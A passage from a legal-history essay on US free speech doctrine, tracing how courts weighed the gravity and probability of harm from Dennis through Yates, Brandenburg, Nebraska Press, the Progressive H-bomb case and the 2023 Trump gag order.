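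Douglas was willing to let the government punish more. He would have had no doubts about convicting the defendants if they had taught sabotage, assassination, bomb-planting or street warfare, and he did not suggest that prosecutors would have had to prove an attack was imminent. But the evidence showed only that they taught Marxist-Leninist doctrine, chiefly from four books, including the *Communist Manifesto* and Lenin's *The State and Revolution*. Anyone could lawfully keep these books in a library or introduce them to a class, so the crime depended on whether the teacher believed in them.

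Douglas then argued that the record contained "no evidence whatsoever" that this teaching had created a clear and present danger. Vinson had pointed to world tension, but Douglas thought that on that reasoning the Court might as well ban the defendants' speech because the Red Army threatened world peace. For Douglas, the main question was how strong the Party was inside the United States. He agreed that its numbers and any foothold in the police, the armed services, the docks or the power plants mattered, but the prosecutors had not proved any of this.

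Douglas thought the Party was feeble. He called its members "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and doubted they could win a single village in an election. In his view, free discussion had exposed communism so thoroughly that it had no political force left. He added that the FBI knew who the Party's followers were and would arrest them overnight if war came with Russia.

Elections are a poor measure of a group that, on Jackson's account, depended on a few loyal people in important posts rather than on numbers. Douglas also relied partly on police surveillance, which is a different safeguard from public debate. His estimate, like Vinson's, came from outside the record. He acknowledged this, and concluded from the disagreement that the Court needed to know the facts before it acted.

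### Who decided that the danger existed

Medina had not let the jury decide the question of danger. He ruled "as matter of law" that if the jurors found the defendants guilty under the statute, there was enough danger to satisfy the First Amendment. Vinson approved, reasoning that the jury decides what the defendants did and the judge decides whether the Constitution protects it. He added that the jury in *Schenck* had not considered the danger either.

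Douglas relied on *Pierce v. United States* (1920), in which the Court had said that a jury should decide whether a pamphlet had a natural tendency to cause the forbidden harm. Vinson dismissed that as a passing remark. Neither justice had much precedent, because in most of the earlier cases, which Douglas listed in an appendix, either no jury had sat or nobody had asked whether the jury should decide.

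Hand had called the probability of the evil a question of fact and reserved only the weighing for judges. Vinson dropped this distinction and treated the whole question as one of law. This mattered because prosecutors must prove the facts of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Hartzel v. United States* (1944), a case about a man who had mailed racist anti-war tracts to army officers and others, the Court applied that standard to the clear and present danger as well, in a passage Frankfurter quoted in *Dennis*. The *Dennis* prosecutors did not have to prove the danger to a jury by any standard. The trial produced a 16,000-page record, but according to Today in Civil Liberties History, an online chronology, the prosecutor relied mainly on Marxist writings and offered no evidence of any planned effort to overthrow the government.

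The judges filled the gap largely through judicial notice, which allows a court to accept well-known facts without proof. This is harmless for facts such as the date of a war, but informed people disagreed about the Communist Party's strength and intentions. Judicial notice also prevents a defendant from challenging a claim of danger by cross-examination, as he could if a witness had made it. Frankfurter acknowledged that the verdict did not establish that the Party was large, well organised or ready to break the law on command, so he relied on congressional hearings, a foreign government's report and common knowledge. Douglas also used judicial notice to assess the Party, but found it harmless.

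The next group of New York defendants tried to change this. They asked the trial judge to let the jury decide the question of danger, or at least to hold a hearing on it himself, but he refused both requests. On appeal, thirteen of them argued that a court should identify the circumstances in which the Party planned to revolt and ask whether those circumstances were probable. Writing for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Flynn* (1954), Harlan rejected this argument. He reasoned that revolutionaries cannot foresee their opportunity, so the government need not identify it. The test required only a setting from which one could reasonably conclude that the defendants' teachings "may result in an attempt at overthrow".

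The trial judge had used an updated version of the list of world events from *Dennis*, and Harlan added that the danger could hardly have shrunk by 1951, when the country was fighting in Korea. But "may result" is a very weak standard, and almost any disciplined revolutionary group would meet it in a tense year. Four years earlier, in the same court, Hand had at least asked for "enough probability to justify its suppression", but the new standard kept little of his discount for improbability.

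### The prosecutions after 1951

The government filed the indictment in *Flynn* on 20 June 1951, sixteen days after the Supreme Court decided *Dennis*. Prosecutors then moved against what officials called the "second tier" of Party leaders in cities such as Cleveland, Seattle, Philadelphia and Denver. According to Today in Civil Liberties History, the government prosecuted 144 people in 15 cities, and courts convicted more than 100 of them.

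In Michigan, the jury convicted six defendants after 59 days of testimony and six hours of deliberation. According to the Reuther Library, Judge Frank Picard offered them a choice between prison and moving to Russia. They declined to leave, and he sentenced them to between four and five years and fined each $10,000, the maximum.

In *Flynn*, the prosecutors charged substantially the same conspiracy as in *Dennis* and named the eleven defendants from that case as fellow conspirators. The judges assessed the danger from the conspiracy as a whole, even though a local official might seem less dangerous than the Party's national leaders. They did not ask how much safer the country would be with these particular people in prison. The prosecutions continued until 1957, when the Supreme Court narrowed the Smith Act in *Yates v. United States*.

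## 1957 to 1982: The Court retreats from Dennis and requires imminence

Prosecutors won convictions in every Smith Act conspiracy case that came to trial between 1951 and 1956, according to the encyclopedia entry *Yates v. United States 354 U.S. 298 (1957)*. The Supreme Court began to pull back in June 1957, at first only by reading the Smith Act narrowly and demanding better evidence, which left Hand's formula in place. In 1969 it adopted a constitutional rule for advocacy of crime that is incompatible with the formula.

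### Advocacy of belief and advocacy of action

In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions of fourteen Communist leaders from California in an opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. Three years earlier, as an appeals judge in *Flynn*, Harlan had accepted that the Party's teaching "may result" in an attempt at revolution. In *Yates* he focused on what the defendants had urged people to do. The prosecution and the defence had both asked the trial judge to tell jurors that they could convict only for advocacy of action, in language calculated to incite people to it. The judge refused because he thought *Dennis* had made the instruction unnecessary.

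Harlan held that the judge had misread *Dennis*. The Smith Act applied only if listeners were urged "to do something, now or in the future", and not merely to believe something. A person could teach that violent revolution was right and hope that it would come without committing a crime. Harlan based this reading on the statute's text and history, so he did not have to decide whether the Constitution also required it.

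He also restated the holding of *Dennis* without Hand's formula. In his version, the First Amendment does not protect training a group for future violence if the group is large and cohesive enough and sufficiently inclined to act, and if circumstances give reasonable grounds to fear that it will. A judge must still predict whether the group will act, but does not weigh the gravity of the harm against its improbability. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Yates v. United States* notes that the Court left open whether the clear and present danger test had survived.

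Harlan then reviewed the trial record and found, at best, about six scattered incidents in which a Party member had called for violent action. He ordered the acquittal of five defendants and allowed the government to retry the other nine. According to the Tarlton Law Library, Justice Clark dissented, arguing that the evidence resembled that in *Dennis*. He had a point, but the Court had refused to review the evidence in *Dennis* in 1951, so Harlan could reject similar evidence without formally contradicting that decision. The government brought almost no further cases against American Communists.

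In June 1961 the Court decided two appeals from people convicted of belonging to the Party. In *Scales v. United States*, Harlan upheld the conviction of Junius Scales, a Party official in North Carolina. He required proof that a member was active, knew of the Party's illegal advocacy and specifically intended to bring about a violent overthrow. He also listed evidence that would not be enough on its own to prove illegal advocacy, including the use of Marxist classics as textbooks, secret meetings and expressions of sympathy for the Soviet Union. The prosecutors also had a witness who had attended a Party training school that Scales helped to direct, where an instructor showed the students how to kill a person with a pencil.

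The same day, Harlan reversed the conviction of John Noto, a Party organiser in western New York, in *Noto v. United States* (1961). Witnesses had described a plan to place members in key industries such as steel, and a pamphlet saying that a strike in steel, railways or mining would paralyse the economy. Harlan accepted that the Party's leaders might have been preparing the way for sabotage, but he found no evidence that they were already urging anyone to commit it. Under Hand's formula, such preparations would count against the defendant because they make a grave harm more probable, but Harlan did not estimate that probability.

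He added that a court must judge a defendant on the evidence at his own trial and not on "what may be supposed to be the tenets of the Communist Party". This left judges much less room to rely on the kind of common knowledge they had used in *Dennis*. Justice Hugo Black agreed that Noto should go free but warned that, to get convictions under this standard, the government would need a permanent staff of informers inside the Party.

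None of these decisions required the violence to be imminent. The trial judge in *Scales* had told jurors that the call to action need not be for "today, tomorrow, next month, or next year". Harlan approved the instruction, writing that *Dennis* and *Yates* had settled that the government may punish present advocacy of future violence. Both sides had assumed the *Dennis* danger test applied, so the Court did not re-examine it.

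The Court was also becoming more protective of antiwar speech. In *Bond v. Floyd* (1966), it held that Georgia's legislature could not refuse to seat Julian Bond for endorsing a statement against the Vietnam War that expressed sympathy for men unwilling to be drafted. The justices read the statement more generously than the Court had read Schenck's leaflet in 1919, and did not treat it as a call to break the law.

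### The Klan rally and the new rule

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, telephoned a reporter at a Cincinnati television station and invited him to a rally at a farm. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) describes the news crew's films of the rally. Twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross with only the news crew present. Brandenburg said in a short speech that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". He also claimed that 400,000 people would march on Congress on the Fourth of July.

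Ohio prosecuted Brandenburg under its Criminal Syndicalism Act of 1919, which closely resembled the California law in *Whitney*. He received a $1,000 fine and a sentence of one to ten years. The justices unanimously reversed the conviction. They held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also likely to bring that action about. Because Ohio's law allowed a jury to convict somebody for advocacy alone, the justices struck it down and overruled *Whitney*.

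The Court did not need such a broad rule to free Brandenburg. Healy (2009) observes in *Brandenburg in a Time of Terror* that Brandenburg had hardly advocated a crime at all, and that the Court could have reversed on that ground under *Yates*. The Court gave no reasons for adding imminence and presented the new test as one its earlier decisions had already established.

### Who wrote it, and whether they had *Masses* in mind

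Justice Abe Fortas wrote the first draft of the *Brandenburg* opinion with help from his law clerk, Martha Field. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio and Its Relationship to Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten*, Field recalls that he thought the test of Holmes and Brandeis sounded protective but that majorities had kept misapplying it. He wanted to revive it in a strict form, so that only a clear, substantial and imminent danger would justify interfering with speech. He was also in a hurry, and by her account the justices approved the draft the day before he resigned from the Court under pressure from President Nixon. The opinion came out some weeks later without an author's name.

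Justice William Brennan's chambers handled the final version. Field compared Fortas's draft with the published opinion and found that Brennan's chambers had made only two changes, cutting a sentence about the facts and removing the words "clear and present danger". This suggests that the new test came from Fortas. A textbook chapter, *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action*, gives the impression that the test replaced Fortas's language at this stage, but Field's comparison is better evidence than the textbook's summary.

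Field does not know how much the deletion mattered, but it probably made Hand's formula harder to revive. If the phrase had stayed in *Brandenburg*, a later judge could have argued that it still had the meaning Chief Justice Vinson gave it in *Dennis*.

Gerald Gunther, Hand's biographer, thought the new test derived partly from *Masses*, Hand's 1917 opinion protecting speech that stops short of urging people to break the law. Field was surprised to read this, because "we did not have *Masses* or Learned Hand in mind at all". She also thinks the *Masses* test is worse, since it makes punishment depend on how speakers happen to express themselves.

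Her recollection is strong evidence of what the drafters intended, but it does not rule out an indirect influence. The opinion relies on *Noto*, in which Harlan had distinguished teaching a doctrine from urging people to act on it, a distinction close to Hand's. The two tests still differ in some cases. Someone who tells young men they have a duty to refuse the draft next year loses protection under *Masses* but keeps it under *Brandenburg*, because the refusal is not imminent.

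Black and Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, joined the *Brandenburg* opinion but wrote separately to say that the "clear and present danger" test should have no place in First Amendment law. They were responding to a draft that still contained that phrase. Black stressed that the Court "simply cites" *Dennis* without endorsing its version of the test.

Justice Douglas rejected every version of the clear and present danger test, whether "strict and tight" or "free-wheeling". He wrote that the threats in the cases since 1919 were "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them seem serious. In a passage reprinted in *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action*, he proposed to separate ideas from overt acts instead, with a rare exception for speech inseparable from action, such as a false shout of fire in a theatre. The cases he reviewed give good reason to distrust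 judges' estimates of danger. But most involved political persuasion by weak groups, so they are poor evidence about speakers who could do real damage.

### Direction, imminence and likelihood

The textbook divides the *Brandenburg* test into three elements: the speaker must directly advocate illegal action, the action must be imminent, and it must be likely to result from the speech. The government must prove all three and cannot use strong proof of one to make up for weak proof of another, whereas under Hand's formula a court may accept a low probability if the harm is grave enough.

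Hand's inequality has no term for the speaker's purpose, so an article that unintentionally makes a revolt more likely counts the same as a call to arms with the same effect. Under *Brandenburg*, the government may punish criminal advocacy only if it is "directed to" producing lawless action. Healy points out that Holmes treated intent and danger as alternatives in 1919, while the Court now requires both.

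Lawyers disagree about how to prove direction. Field understands it as specific intent, meaning the speaker wanted the harm to happen. The textbook reports that many lower courts look for that intent in the words themselves. A careful speaker can get around this approach by inciting harm without openly calling for it, as Mark Antony does in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* when he turns a crowd against Brutus while calling him honourable. The textbook's modern example is the Rwandan radio broadcasts of 1994, which spurred listeners to massacre with little more than the phrase "go to work".

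The imminence requirement reverses Hand's deliberate change from "remoteness" to "improbability". After *Brandenburg*, a delay before the harm is enough to protect the speaker. If a speaker urges followers to start an uprising in five years, the government cannot punish the advocacy, even if there is a 90% chance that they will do it and the expected harm could be enormous. The textbook connects the rule to Brandeis's argument for more speech.

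The Court did not say what probability counts as "likely". Healy suggests a "substantial chance" or "fair probability", and some critics allege that judges simply check whether the crime took place. But on any ordinary meaning, the word excludes very small probabilities. In the earlier example, there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster of 100,000 units, and Hand's formula allows a restriction that would prevent the disaster at a burden of 50 units. Under *Brandenburg* the government loses because a 0.1% chance is not likely, and the judge never considers the size of the disaster. The government would still lose if the disaster were 10 million units, even though the expected harm would then be 10,000 units, or 200 times the burden of the restriction.

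The word "likely" therefore sets a minimum probability for the lawless action, but not for the disaster that might follow from it. Suppose a speaker urges a crowd to break into a chemical plant at once. There is a 90% chance that the crowd will do it, and one in 900 such break-ins causes the disaster. The chance of disaster is again 0.1%, but this time the government may punish the speaker, because the break-in is itself a crime and is both imminent and likely.

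The test as written also doesn't require the harm to be grave. If that break-in could do only 10 units of harm, the expected harm would be 9 units, and Hand's formula would not justify a restriction that itself did 50 units of harm. The government could still meet the *Brandenburg* test, although Brandeis had insisted in *Whitney* that the evil be serious.

Field later wished that the opinion had said more about how grave a harm must be before the government may act. She thinks only substantial dangers should qualify, and notes that the meaning of "danger" had been unclear since *Schenck*. Holmes might have meant the danger that one man would refuse to serve, or that the whole war effort would collapse, which would be much graver but also much more remote. She does not propose that a graver harm should excuse a lower probability.

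### How soon is imminent

The Court first applied the test in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). More than a hundred antiwar protesters had blocked a street, and after police moved them to the kerb, Gregory Hess shouted that they would take the street "later" or "again" (witnesses disagreed). Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The state's highest court accepted the trial judge's finding that he had intended to incite further lawless action and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that his words were at worst "advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time".

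As Healy notes, several scholars think Hess almost certainly meant later the same day. If so, a delay of a few hours can be too long to count as imminent. But the Court may have cared more that he named no time than that the time was too far off. The harm was also trivial, a blocked road, so the case provides little evidence of how the justices would treat a call for mass murder later the same day.

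In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi won damages from the organisers of a Black boycott of their shops. They blamed Charles Evers, an NAACP field secretary who had threatened retaliation against Black residents who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected his speeches, partly because the violence came weeks or months later. It did not say how soon violence would have had to follow for Evers to be liable. Healy doubts that *Brandenburg* was the right test, since Evers was threatening people rather than urging them to commit crimes.

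The Court also judged imminence differently in the two cases. In *Hess* the justices looked at when the speaker wanted people to act, while in *Claiborne* they looked at when people did act. The *Brandenburg* test seems to require imminence in both senses, because the speech must be directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

At least one lower court applied the imminence requirement less strictly in this period. In *People v. Rubin* (1979), a man had offered a reward to anyone who killed or injured a member of the American Nazi Party at an event five weeks away, and a California appeals court found the danger imminent. *Digitizing Brandenburg* (Green 2019) contrasts this result with *Brandenburg* and suggests that sympathy for white supremacists and hostility to the left may explain many of the cases. That might help explain *Rubin*, but the Supreme Court ruled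 for an antiwar protester in *Hess* and for civil rights activists in *Claiborne*.

Green would define imminence by causation instead of time, so that a crime is imminent when it is ready to take place, even if it is weeks away. A Montana trial judge took a similar approach in 1995, writing that imminent harm "means a result that is highly predictable". This would bring back Hand's idea that a probable harm matters equally whenever it comes, but not his formula, because a one-in-a-thousand disaster is not highly predictable.

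### Whether *Dennis* is still law

In *Brandenburg*, the justices overruled *Whitney* by name but not *Dennis*, which they cited as one of the decisions that had discredited *Whitney*. They added in a footnote that the Court had upheld the Smith Act in 1951 on the theory that the Act embodied the same principle as the new test, and that *Yates* had emphasised this.

The footnote is wrong about both *Dennis* and *Yates*. The jury in *Dennis* had found an intention to overthrow the government as soon as circumstances allowed, which could have been decades away. The footnote cites pages 320 to 324 of *Yates*, but on page 321 Harlan wrote that the *Dennis* verdict did not show advocacy directed at, or creating a danger of, "immediate overthrow". The unsigned opinion does not mention *Scales*, in which Harlan had said most plainly that advocacy of future violence was punishable. Healy calls the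 footnote "either disingenuous or written by someone who had read neither *Dennis* nor *Yates*".

In Field's kinder explanation, Fortas wanted to show that earlier decisions had already repudiated the harsh version of the danger test, possibly because an unsigned opinion seemed an unsuitable place to announce a new approach. Vinson had written in *Dennis* that later cases "inclined toward the Holmes-Brandeis rationale", so Fortas had some basis for citing him against *Whitney*. But Vinson went on to adopt Hand's formula. Field concedes that the footnote caused confusion and suggests that Brennan should have removed it.

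The main argument that *Dennis* is no longer good law is that its rule conflicts with *Brandenburg*'s. The eleven Communist leaders would win under *Brandenburg*, because nobody proved that they had urged imminent violence or were likely to produce it. The Court applied the *Brandenburg* test as settled law in *Hess* and *Claiborne*, and the National Constitution Center describes *Brandenburg* as good law today. Healy concludes that *Dennis* is "a remnant of abandoned doctrine". He would adjust the *Brandenburg* requirements only for extremely minor and extremely serious crimes.

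The Supreme Court has never overruled *Dennis*, however, and it insists that only it may overrule its own decisions. None of the Court's three applications of the *Brandenburg* test involved a disciplined organisation planning to seize power. Justice Jackson had argued in 1951 that a test suited to street-corner speakers would not suit such a group, and the Klan rally in *Brandenburg*, held in an empty field, was much closer to street-corner speech.

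*Dennis* could also remain good law as a decision about conspiracy. Lower courts hold that agreements to commit crimes fall outside *Brandenburg*, even though people make them in words. The indictment in *Dennis* alleged an agreement to organise, teach and advocate, but the U.S. Supreme Court later described the conspiracy in *Yates* as "an agreement to accomplish overthrow at some future time". If that description is right, a court could uphold the convictions without applying the *Brandenburg* test or Hand's formula, because the agreement itself would be the crime.

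*Brandenburg* is best read as replacing the formula as the test for criminal advocacy, although the Court has not formally overruled *Dennis*. A judge who must find that lawless action is both imminent and likely cannot excuse the lack of either because the harm would be grave. But the Court has not rejected the formula for every kind of speech case. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), it used Hand's words to decide whether a judge could stop newspapers from reporting a murder suspect's confession.

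## 1971 to 2026: Gag orders and publication bans, where gravity is still weighed against probability

The *Brandenburg* test covers people who urge others to break the law. A newspaper that prints a suspect's confession or a military secret doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and the harm may follow even if every reader disapproves of it. When officials try to suppress such information, judges still weigh the gravity of the harm against its probability, and in 1976 the Supreme Court did so in Hand's own words. But the Court has usually required the harm to be highly probable, however grave it would be.

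### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, and all nine justices wrote separately.

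Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea. A 10% chance of a serious military setback might have justified a ban under Hand's formula, but it would not have satisfied Stewart or Brennan. Neither spoke for a majority, so the Court had still not settled how probable the harm must be.

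### Hand's formula in a murder case

In October 1975 police found six members of the Kellie family murdered at their home in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. They arrested Erwin Simants the next morning. To protect his right to an impartial jury, a state judge barred the press from reporting on his confession and several other subjects until the court had chosen a jury. Nebraska's highest court narrowed the order to confessions and other facts "strongly implicative" of Simants.

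In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976), Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted Hand's formula as the test for the gag order at issue. To apply it, he considered the amount of news coverage, whether other measures would have reduced its effects, and how well the order would have prevented the danger.

His questions filled two gaps that Hand left in 1950. Judges now had to check for alternatives before calling a restriction necessary, and estimate how much an order would lower the probability of harm.

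Burger accepted that coverage would be intense and might influence jurors, but called the trial judge's view of its effect "of necessity speculative". Brennan pointed out that the only witness on the need for the order was another judge, who cited media publicity, lawyers' statements and "[c]onversation around the courthouse". The trial judge had also made no findings on alternatives to the order, such as moving or postponing the trial, questioning jurors closely about their opinions, or telling them to consider only the evidence in court.

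Burger doubted that the order would have worked. In such a small town, rumours would spread by word of mouth and might do more damage than accurate reports. A Nebraska court also had limited power over news organisations elsewhere, and witnesses had already described Simants's statements at a hearing open to the public.

The Court struck the order down. Burger wrote that few could doubt how much harm pretrial publicity can do, but that nobody had shown the probability of that harm "with the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require". He required this certainty, which Hand's formula does not, because a prior restraint takes effect at once, whereas a criminal penalty normally takes effect only after the defendant has used up his appeals.

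One could express the same concern within Hand's inequality by assigning prior restraints a higher burden, C. But then even a very unlikely harm could justify a ban if it were grave enough, which Burger's wording seems to rule out. The case did not really test the point, since the harm was an unfair trial for one man and the Court could have ordered a new trial.

Brennan, joined by Stewart and Thurgood Marshall, would have gone further and forbidden all prior restraints on the press to protect a fair trial. Justice Byron White doubted that such an order could ever be justified. According to an article published by the Nebraska Supreme Court, many commentators expected Burger's test to rule out nearly all prior restraints. In 1994 Justice Harry Blackmun, ruling alone in *CBS v. Davis*, wrote that a gag order requires an evil "both great and certain", according to the Reporters Committee for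 Freedom of the Press' *Gag orders on the press*. If certainty is a separate requirement, courts have little room to apply Hand's formula, which lets the gravity of a harm make up for its improbability.

### Weighing without deference to the legislature

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978), Burger applied a similar weighing to punishment after publication. The *Virginian Pilot* had accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a named judge. Virginia made it a crime to reveal such proceedings, and a court fined the newspaper's owner $500. The state's highest court admitted that the record contained no "actual facts" showing a clear and present danger to the administration of justice. It upheld the conviction anyway, because the legislature had found that such disclosures were dangerous.

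Burger questioned whether the danger test was relevant and rejected the state court's "mechanical application" of it. Properly applied, he wrote, the test requires judges to decide for themselves how imminent and how great the danger is. They must then weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the value of open discussion, and consider whether other measures would work. More than 40 other states had similar commissions and did not prosecute outsiders for revealing their work, which suggested that Virginia did not need such prosecutions either.

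Burger asked judges to weigh the same factors as Hand, though he did not cite him here, and he restored imminence as a separate factor. He also settled an old dispute over who judges the danger, rejecting the deference to legislatures that Sanford had shown in *Gitlow* and Frankfurter in *Dennis*. He quoted Brandeis's contrary view from *Whitney* and held that a legislative finding cannot limit a court's inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake. Otherwise, he reasoned, legislatures would define the scope of a freedom that is supposed to restrain them.

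Burger then repeated the strict requirements of *Bridges* and *Craig*, under which even a very grave evil cannot justify punishment if it is unlikely. Those requirements are hard to reconcile with the balancing he had just described, but he did not have to choose between the two approaches because the newspaper's article posed too little risk to justify punishment under either.

Stewart, concurring, would have let the government punish a newspaper for publishing a secret only where the need for secrecy was "manifestly overwhelming". He named national defence as the most obvious example. A case about national defence secrets reached a federal court in Wisconsin ten months later.

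### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 an editor at *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked it to check the technical details. The article's title began with the words "The H-Bomb Secret". Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that covers information about the design of atomic weapons. They offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused and the government sued.

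In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren banned the magazine from publishing the technical passages until a full trial. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Warren found that the magazine had such reason, and added that the danger would have justified the ban even without the statute.

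The government relied on sworn statements. The Secretary of State wrote that publication would help thermonuclear weapons spread. The Secretary of Defense wrote that it would substantially increase the risk of their spread and lead to their use or threats to use them. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote that the article described design concepts that were not in the public literature and that, he believed, scientists outside the government's weapons programmes did not know.

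The magazine answered that Morland had used public information any diligent person could find. According to a statement reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. The same collection quotes experts who thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the secret from public documents.

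Warren considered appointing a panel of experts on the danger, but decided that this would only add more opinions to those he already had. So he judged between the two sides' experts mainly from their written statements, without hearing them cross-examined. He concluded that the article contained vital concepts that were not publicly available, and was more accurate and complete than anything in print.

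He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner. He did not claim that a reader could build a bomb from it, because that would take a large industrial base and a group of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote. To show how much time a simple idea can save, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equation, an omission nobody noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, although the United States had first exploded one some 26 years earlier.

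The magazine's lawyers said other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren replied that delay can be valuable in itself, and pointed out that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to change the course of the Second World War.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that a mistaken ban would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct it. Mistakenly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. Because people must be alive to enjoy freedom of speech, he thought most judges facing a stark choice between protecting life and protecting speech would protect life first.

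Irreversibility is a good reason to treat the two mistakes differently, but Warren compared only their size, and a judge also needs to know how likely each one is. Suppose annihilation would do 10 million units of harm and the ban does 50 units of harm to free speech. If publication raises the probability of annihilation by one in 100,000, the expected harm is 100 units and Hand's formula allows the ban. If it raises the probability by one in a million, the expected harm is 10 units and the formula does not allow it. Warren's argument would support the ban in both cases, and at almost any lower probability.

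Warren did not cite Hand or *Dennis*, but his reasoning has the same flaw as Vinson's opinion in that case, which combined the probability of an attempted revolt with the gravity of a successful one. Warren found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", but the damage he described was that other countries would be able to make thermonuclear weapons sooner. He measured the gravity of the harm by annihilation, which would happen only if a country used the article to build a bomb it would otherwise have built later or not at all, and a nuclear war then broke out because of it. He did not estimate the probability of either step.

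He also compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, the exception the Supreme Court had allowed in *Near*. An enemy who learns when a ship sails can attack it within days, while a new hydrogen bomb takes years to develop. Warren answered that a nuclear war can now start without warning. This is true, but it concerns how fast a war would start once a country had the weapons, not how soon the article would enable a country to build them.

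Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers as historical documents whose release threatened little more than embarrassment. That was unfair to Stewart, who had accepted that some of them should stay secret but still required near-certain damage before he would ban their publication. Warren claimed to have met Stewart's test, and his finding of direct and immediate damage uses the test's language. But his legal conclusion relied on a "likelihood" of such injury, and he wrote in other findings that the article "could" speed up another country's work.

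Warren gave little weight to the speech that a ban would suppress. He saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that printing the details would prove that the system of secrecy did not work, which would be hard to show without them. Warren acknowledged that a ban would restrict the magazine's rights in a "drastic and substantial fashion". Yet he formally found that, on balance, it would not substantially harm the defendants.

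Warren was uneasy about the decision, and before issuing the ban he offered both sides a panel of five mediators. He took the idea of an out-of-court settlement from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might raise the same conflict.

### How the ban collapsed

The ban covered more than the article. In a June interview with MPR (1979), Knoll said that he could not discuss the article's specific contents or even confirm or deny what other publications had printed. This made it hard for him to explain the case to the public. Other people were free to investigate, and the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to search for the secret in public libraries.

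According to EBSCO's account of the case, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union then found detailed technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a library open to the public at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, he responded with a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing public sources that revealed the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it.

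The government dropped its case after other newspapers published the information, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, an account sympathetic to the magazine. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the closest precedent for suppressing information to prevent a remote catastrophe is one trial judge's decision.

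The absence of a thermonuclear war since then is only weak evidence that Warren overestimated the danger. If publication had created a one-in-a-thousand chance of war, war would still have been very unlikely. How easily other people found the information is better evidence against the ban. Warren had believed Bethe, who was confident that outsiders did not know the design, but within months outsiders had assembled much of it from public sources. A government with medium-sized industry and its own physicists could presumably have done the same.

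A ban does less good if others are likely to publish the information anyway, even if the danger is real. Suppose publication added 100 units of expected harm, as in the first case above, but there was a 90% chance that the information would come out anyway. The ban would then avert only 10 units of expected harm while doing 50 units of harm to free speech. Warren considered whether the information was already public, but not how likely other people were to publish it. He might have considered that too if he had asked, as Burger did in *Nebraska Press*, how well an order would work.

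The ban may even have made things worse. It drew attention to an article in a small magazine and gave reporters and scientists a reason to look for the secret. When officials classified the Argonne letter, they hinted that its sources were the right ones. On Warren's argument about time, the six-month delay might have had some value, but only if a foreign weapons programme needed the article and could not have used the same public sources. The case is weaker evidence about secrets that outsiders cannot piece together.

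Warren's opinion also fits Masur's (2007) argument in *Probability Thresholds* that lower courts have traditionally weighed costs against benefits when free speech conflicts with national security, while the Supreme Court has insisted on a minimum probability of harm.

### The gag order on Donald Trump

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump for conspiring to overturn the 2020 presidential election. He began using social media to attack people involved in the case, and the trial judge barred the parties and their lawyers from public statements that "target" the prosecutors, court staff or likely witnesses. Trump appealed, and in December a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld part of the order in an opinion by Millett (2023), *United States of America v. Donald J. Trump*.

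Trump's lawyers argued that the judge could restrict his speech only if it posed a clear and present danger to the trial. Judge Patricia Millett replied that the Supreme Court had declined in *Landmark* to treat this phrase as a formula for deciding cases. She read *Landmark* as requiring courts to weigh the "imminence and magnitude of the danger" against the need for free expression whenever they restrict speech about judicial proceedings. She also held that *Brandenburg* does not limit a trial judge's power to protect a trial from what its participants say, even when the danger comes from how their listeners react.

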